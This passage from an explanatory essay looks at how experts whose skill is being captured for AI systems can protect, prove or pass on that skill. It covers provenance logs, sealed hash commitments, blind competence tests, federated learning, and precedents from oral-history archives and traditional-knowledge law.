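An expert who cares about her successors could make their training a condition of sharing her skill. She might agree to twenty interviews if the company takes on two apprentices a year for ten years and lets them practise on her recorded cases. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets a contract give enforceable rights to a class of people who don't yet exist when it is signed. This would help an apprentice whom the company hired and then failed to train, but if the company hired nobody, no one could show that she was the apprentice it should have taken on. It would therefore be better to give a union or a local college the right to enforce the promise.

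Few experts will bargain on behalf of future workers they don't know, so any protection would have to come mostly from public policy. Ide suggests taxing some uses of entry-level automation, subsidising junior jobs that come with good mentors, or paying for residencies like those in medicine. The subsidies would have to depend on who does the training, because in Ide's model the damage can happen even when every novice has a job.

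Autor and Thompson propose universal basic capital, under which everyone would own a meaningful stake in productive assets from birth. Nobody would have to show that they had lost a job to an assistant or contributed to it, so the proposal suits people who weren't there when the company made the recording. The dividends would give the 2031 applicant some income from the machines that do the work, but they wouldn't teach her to diagnose a pump. She would learn that better with access to the engineer's original recordings, including the cases the engineer got wrong, than with an assistant that gives only the answer.

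## Can a record prove a contribution without giving the skill away?

The recordings that could teach the 2031 applicant could also train an AI to do the applicant's job. A retiring engineer may therefore want to prove what she knows before deciding who can have it. She might need proof to claim payment, to win consulting work, or to answer a former employer who accuses her of taking its secrets. Depending on the claim, she would have to show who contributed the skill, when, on what terms, and how good she was at it.

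A provenance record, which lists who contributed what, when, on what terms, and what was made from it, suits skill that an expert has already handed over. In this reference, a non-extractive record means one that proves a contribution or a competence without letting others reproduce the skill, so it suits skill the expert still holds.

Without either, experts tend to lose track of what they contributed. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, describes teaching specialists who contributed "tips and tricks" to an AI project and refined the criteria for judging its output. It found that such experts may be paid by the hour but often get little recognition and have little control over how their contributions are later used.

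### Three measures for skill a company already holds

Ekelhart and colleagues propose three measures. The first is write-time provenance, in which the system logs each contribution when storing or changing it, because reconstructing the history afterwards is much harder. Their minimum record has seven fields. Suppose a refrigeration technician who is about to retire once corrected an assistant's advice about a dairy compressor that kept tripping. The record of her correction might look like this.

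| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contributor | Technician 0417 |
| Residence (where the material sits) | Library of examples that the repair assistant searches |
| Source | Her correction of the assistant's draft, 14 May 2025 |
| Purpose | Helping the company's own technicians diagnose faults |
| Confidentiality label | General lesson may leave with her; dairy's name and service history may not |
| Transformation event | Reviewer shortened it to an example, 2 June 2025; engineers tuned an adapter on it, 9 September 2025 |
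| Successor link | Assistant released in January 2026 |

The entry identifies the technician and, if the system dates each event, shows when she contributed. It covers her terms only partly, because "purpose" records what the company intended, not what she agreed to or was owed. It also doesn't show whether she was right about the compressor. To settle claims for payment, a company would need to add a link to her contract and evidence of her competence.

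Existing standards could supply the format for such a record. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) describes PROV, a W3C web standard that represents any history as entities, activities and agents. Here the correction and the adapter are entities, reviewing and tuning are activities, and the technician and the reviewer are agents. Another standard, CRediT, names the types of contribution people make to a research paper, such as methodology and editing. It could help separate the technician's diagnosis from the reviewer's shortening of it.

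The second measure is to separate what the expert can take with her from what must stay. *CogniLife* (2026), a proposed design for a marketplace of AI agents, gives the example of someone instructing a coding assistant. She tells it to show both readings of an ambiguous requirement and ask before choosing, and to use "our Python formatter" for this project. The first instruction is a habit that would help anywhere, while the second applies only to this project. The design would also remove text written by the assistant or other people, and check whether a habit recurs across tasks or its owner endorses it.

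For the technician, the portable part might be "if a compressor trips on the first warm day of the year, check the airflow over the condenser before adding refrigerant". The dairy's name and the service visit it skipped would be left out. Software can suggest how to divide an entry, but Ekelhart and colleagues think a person must decide which statements are craft, which are company process and which belong to a client. They propose splitting the entry when the system first writes it.

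Their third measure is an exit procedure that the company can carry out and somebody can check. Suppose the log lists 214 items from the technician:

- Of 160 notes and examples in searchable stores, she takes the general lessons from 100, and the other 60 stay because they describe customers' equipment.
- She takes copies of four prompt templates, with customers' names removed.
- The company records that it can't remove the remaining 50 corrections, because it used them to tune a model.

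A checker then compares her 104 exported items with the log, scans them again for confidential material and tests whether a reader could still identify a customer. The procedure makes it possible to divide the items, but how to divide them is a matter for law or contract.

Current platforms offer these measures only in part. The EU's AI Act requires some record-keeping for high-risk systems, but not for individual contributors. Employers have their own reasons to keep fuller records than the Act requires. Without a log, a company can't show that client material stayed behind when an employee left, and it may be unable to move the skill it has captured away from a software vendor.

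*ANML* (2026) would link such records to pay by weighting contributors' data according to its quality during training and paying contributors in proportion to those weights. In its experiments, judging a contributor across all their samples had a three- to fourfold advantage over judging each sample alone. The weights reflect the quality of a contribution rather than the difference it makes, so forty support workers with the same excellent correction could all receive high weights.

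### How to seal an account

An expert who hasn't handed over a skill can write an account of it, lock the account away, and still prove later that it existed on a certain date. The method, which cryptographers call a commitment, relies on a hash function. This turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, its hash. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file. The technician would proceed as follows:

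1. She writes her account, *m*, including the cues she uses and cases she got wrong.
2. Software picks a long random number, *r*, and computes *c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two end to end.
3. She signs *c* with a private digital key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature.
4. A time-stamping service adds the date and its own signature. It sees only *c*.
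5. She keeps *m* and *r*, or leaves them with a trustee such as a solicitor or a union. She gives *c* and the signatures to anyone who may need the proof.
6. To open the seal, she shows a verifier *m* and *r*, and the verifier computes the hash again to see whether it matches.

Before the expert opens the seal, the verifier knows only that whoever held her key had fixed the contents of some file by the date of the seal. Once she opens it, the verifier can read the account and knows that nobody has altered it since then. The seal doesn't show that the account is correct, that the expert was the first to work it out, or even that she wrote it.

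The random number is needed because good advice is often short, which makes it easier to guess. Without the number, a competitor who suspected that the file contained one sentence about condenser airflow could hash that sentence and ten thousand variants in well under a second and look for a match. If *r* has 256 binary digits, the competitor would also have to guess which of 2²⁵⁶ possible values she used.

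An expert may not want to reveal all her recorded cases to settle a dispute about one fault. If she has 200 cases, she could hash each one separately with its own random number, then keep hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. She signs and dates only that final hash. To show later that case 57 was in the record, she reveals that case, its random number and at most eight of the other hashes, without revealing the other 199 cases.

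Ordinary accidents can ruin a seal. If she loses *r*, or a new word processor saves the file in a slightly different format, the hashes won't match. Signature methods also weaken over time, so a seal meant to last thirty years needs a fresh time stamp now and then.

The Republic of Korea has a similar scheme in law for trade secrets. The holder registers a document's "electronic fingerprint", or hash, with an approved agency and keeps the document. If the document's fingerprint later matches the registered one, the agency can certify the document, and the law deems the holder to have possessed the information on the day of registration. People had used the service 215,000 times by the end of 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG CNS and Others Designated*. Agencies can now issue the certificates electronically and in English, according to the Ministry of Intellectual Property's *'Originality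 Certificates for Trade Secrets' to be Issued Electronically and in English* (2026).

The Korean service is open to individuals as well as companies. One suggested use is recording an idea before submitting it to a contest, to prove who had it. The published total doesn't show whether any worker has used it for her own skill.

A seal could help the technician prove that she had a method before her company interviewed her about it, but having the method doesn't mean she owns it. The proof would support her claim that the method was general skill. It could also show that she had held back something her contract required her to disclose. If the account contains the company's trade secrets, she has also written them down and taken them home, which courts tend to hold against departing employees. She would be safer sealing an account of her own craft that leaves out customers' details.

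### How can an expert prove competence without explaining it?

A sealed account might be nonsense, so an examiner could test the technician on forty faults that other people have already solved and she has never seen, asking only for the diagnosis. If she gets 34 right, the examiner signs a statement giving the score, the date and the kinds of fault. A client can then judge her ability without learning how she reasons.

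A score of 34 out of 40, or 85 percent, is consistent with a true success rate of about 71 to 93 percent, using a 95 percent confidence interval. The statement should also include other people's scores, because 34 is little evidence of expertise if apprentices get 32.

A test like this eases a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. With a signed score, the technician can offer evidence of what her knowledge is worth before she reveals any of it.

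Forensic science already uses blind tests of skilled judgement. The Houston Forensic Science Center, for instance, mixes invented cases into its examiners' ordinary work so that they don't know which ones are tests. The tests are meant to check quality, not to protect the examiners' skill, but they show that an organisation can measure judgement without asking people to explain it.

The technician's score is evidence only about her, because her sealed account might omit the cues she relied on. A trustee could check the account by letting one junior technician study it in confidence and testing him on new faults before and after. If his score rises from 20 to 28, he probably learned something from the account, though practice on the first test might explain part of the gain. The drawback is that one more person then knows what is in the account.

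### Credentials, data stores and federated learning

The examiner could issue the signed score as a verifiable credential, a format standardized by W3C. The technician keeps the credential, perhaps on her phone, and a client can check the examiner's signature to confirm that the score is not forged, without contacting the examiner. Some versions let her reveal the score while hiding other details, such as her date of birth. A credential would be useful to a retiree whose old employer has closed or no longer answers letters. However, a valid signature doesn't show that the test was reliable, since an examiner who passes everybody can also sign credentials.

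A personal data store lets a worker keep control of her original material by holding it in her own repository, where other services must request access. Ekelhart and colleagues suggest a workplace version that the worker controls alone or together with the employer. It would hold her prompts, examples and general lessons, while customer records stayed in the company's systems. She could cut off access when she retired, but she couldn't take back anything a company had already copied or used for training.

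Federated learning protects raw records from whoever runs the training. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changed numbers. A central server then averages them, giving more weight to sites with more records:

new value = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + …) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …),

where *n* is a site's number of records and *w* is the value it sends back. If one plant has 300 records and would raise a number by 0.04, and another has 100 records and would leave it alone, the shared model raises it by 0.03.

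Federated learning keeps the technicians' notes at their plants but still trains the shared model on them, so it gives the skill away while keeping the files private. Companies may add differential privacy, which puts random noise into training so that the model reveals little about any one person's data. If that protection covers everything a technician contributed, it also makes it very hard for her to show from the model that she contributed, so she would need a separate log to get credit.

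### Precedents from oral history and traditional knowledge

Oral historians have long recorded people talking about their work while leaving them some control over the recording. National Life Stories, a programme at the British Library, has recorded long interviews with scientists and engineers. Good practice is to explain the project beforehand and ask for a signed release afterwards, when the speaker knows what she has said. The release covers copyright and access, and she can close part of the recording for some years or until she dies. By contrast, specialists who train AI usually assign their rights before they have written anything.

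A court can force an archive to break an embargo. Boston College's Belfast Project recorded former paramilitaries from the conflict in Northern Ireland, who expected their interviews to stay closed until they died. In 2011 American prosecutors, acting on a British request, subpoenaed some of the tapes, and courts made the college hand over several interviews. If a former employer sued the technician, a court might likewise order her trustee to open the account.

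Indigenous peoples have long dealt with outsiders who profit from their knowledge. Peru's *Law Introducing a Protection Regime for the Collective Knowledge of Indigenous Peoples* (2002) covers knowledge about the properties and uses of plants, animals and other living things. A people can have its knowledge entered in a confidential national register, which third parties may not consult. The application must contain a full description of the knowledge, whereas the Korean agencies hold only a hash. Confidentiality in Peru therefore depends on the staff of the government office that runs the register.

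Peru's law also sets terms for commercial use. A company needs a renewable written licence of one to three years, in Spanish and the people's own language. The company makes an initial payment and then pays the people at least 5 percent of gross sales, while at least another 10 percent goes to a development fund for Indigenous peoples. It can't sublicense the knowledge without permission. If a people alleges an infringement of its rights, the defendant has the burden of proof.

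Through Local Contexts, a non-profit organisation registered in the Navajo Nation in 2022, Indigenous communities create labels that institutions attach to collections and data. The labels show where material came from and how the community expects people to use it, and they include a permanent identifier that software can read. One label, quoted in Oregon Digital's *Local Contexts*, corrects "historical mistakes or exclusions", especially in the names of the people who made a work. A similar label could accompany the technician's lesson into a dataset, but these labels have no legal force, so a company that ignored one would face embarrassment rather than a lawsuit.

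In May 2024 the member states of WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, adopted a treaty on patents for inventions based on genetic resources or associated traditional knowledge. Applicants would have to disclose the country the resource came from or the people who provided the knowledge, or declare that they don't know. Patent offices would not have to check the answer. A country could not revoke a patent solely because the applicant had failed to disclose this information, except in cases of fraud.

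The treaty needs 15 parties to take effect. By July 2026 it had four (Malawi, Uganda, Albania and Peru), and the United States firmly opposed it, according to ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026). A comparable rule for AI would require developers to name the experts whose records they had used. An unchecked declaration would be weak evidence, but developers would need to keep a list of those experts to make one.

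AI is also making older protections harder to apply. At a September 2026 meeting reported by WHO (2026), the law professor Margo Bagley said AI could speed up the discovery of drugs based on traditional medicine but also make it harder to trace what knowledge holders had contributed.

None of the traditional-knowledge schemes appears to have covered an individual worker's professional skill. Peru's rights belong to whole peoples, Local Contexts reserves its labels for communities, and the treaty concerns patents. The subject matter is similar, since the WIPO definition of traditional knowledge that Local Contexts uses includes know-how and skills, but the owner is a group. Group ownership might suit a workshop whose members all learned from one another better than a lone expert.

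### Can she show that a model used her skill?

A sealed account can establish what the technician knew and when, but it can't show that a company's model learned it from her. If she kept the account sealed, the company never had it, so a model that gives the same advice must have got it somewhere else, perhaps from her old emails or from a colleague with the same teacher.

Researchers can test whether a model reproduces particular material, or estimate which training data influenced an answer. Ekelhart and colleagues treat both methods as supporting evidence, since neither gives a guarantee. Both also depend on identifiable traces of the contribution, and an expert's habit, such as checking the airflow first, leaves fewer traces than a distinctive paragraph.

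Sealing does make a test for copying harder to rig, because nobody could accuse the technician of picking her examples after seeing the assistant's answers. Suppose she seals ten unusual judgements before she retires, and a technician who hadn't learned from her would have a one in five chance of sharing each. Years later, the company's assistant makes eight of the ten. If the judgements were independent, a match at least that good would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 attempts. But technicians from the same workshop share whole sets of habits, so a chance match would be far more likely than that, and the skill might have come from any of them.

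Peru's rule on the burden of proof is a more practical answer. A company could quickly show what it had used if it had kept a good log, and would be at a disadvantage if it hadn't. But if the rule applied to every expert, it would encourage claims from anyone whose methods resembled a model's. It would be fairer to shift the burden to the company only after a worker had shown that it recorded her.

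### Answers and logs

Keeping the reasoning secret doesn't protect the ability, because a model can learn from answers alone, as the tuna grader did. How much the answers reveal depends on how many there are. If each of the forty test faults has four possible diagnoses, each answer carries at most two bits of information, and all forty carry at most 80 bits, about as much as ten characters of plain text. If the examiner destroys the answers and signs only the score, outsiders learn less than six bits.

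A consultant who answers 5,000 questions in full paragraphs gives away far more. Her client could train a model on the answers even if she never explained how she reached them. A contract can forbid this, but she would have to prove that the client had broken it, which is hard for the reasons just described. The technician can therefore take a short test fairly safely, but if a client's system records her work for years, she can't expect to keep her skill to herself.

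The logs also put the technician at risk, because a record detailed enough to calculate her pay also lets a manager count her corrections and compare her with younger colleagues. Meta promised to separate its recordings from employees' identities, but a provenance log may attach a name to every action.

A company can reduce the risk by logging only what people put into a shared store, not their earlier keystrokes and abandoned drafts. The log could also identify people by number instead of name, as the technician's entry does, while a union keeps the list matching numbers to names. Or it could store a hash of her name combined with a random number, and she would reveal both only if she wanted to claim credit or payment. Her manager might still recognise her from the dates and the customers, so the company would also need a rule against using the log in performance reviews.

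### Keeping rare skills alive

Nobody can learn from a sealed account, and this does the most harm when few other people have the skill. If 500 technicians can diagnose the same compressor, the public loses almost nothing when one of them seals her account, but she gains little to bargain with. Sealing the account gives the last person with the skill a strong bargaining position, but everyone else loses the skill if she dies before anyone opens it.

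Opening the record later may not be enough to recover the skill. The United States made a classified material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, until 1989. When it needed more, the plant was gone and few of the original staff remained. Los Alamos National Laboratory later described how engineers rebuilt the process but got poor results, because modern methods removed an impurity the material needed. The original makers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so even a complete account of what they knew would have left it out.

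People usually find such gaps when they try to use an account, as happened in the baker's test case with the cold tray. An account that stays sealed until its author dies can't improve this way. It is therefore in the public interest for at least one other person to learn the skill while the expert can still answer questions. The expert can teach that person without giving the skill to an AI developer. Peru's law leaves Indigenous peoples free to exchange knowledge among themselves in the traditional way and protects future generations' right to use and develop it, but outsiders who want to sell products based on it must obtain a licence. The technician could likewise teach apprentices freely and keep the written account from any company that hadn't agreed to her terms.

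She would still need time and a reason to teach, and her employer may no longer want apprentices. Japan designates individual masters of some traditional crafts and performing arts, popularly known as Living National Treasures, and gives each ¥2 million a year towards refining the skill and training successors. A similar grant for the last few people who can repair an old kind of compressor would cost much less than rediscovering how to do it.
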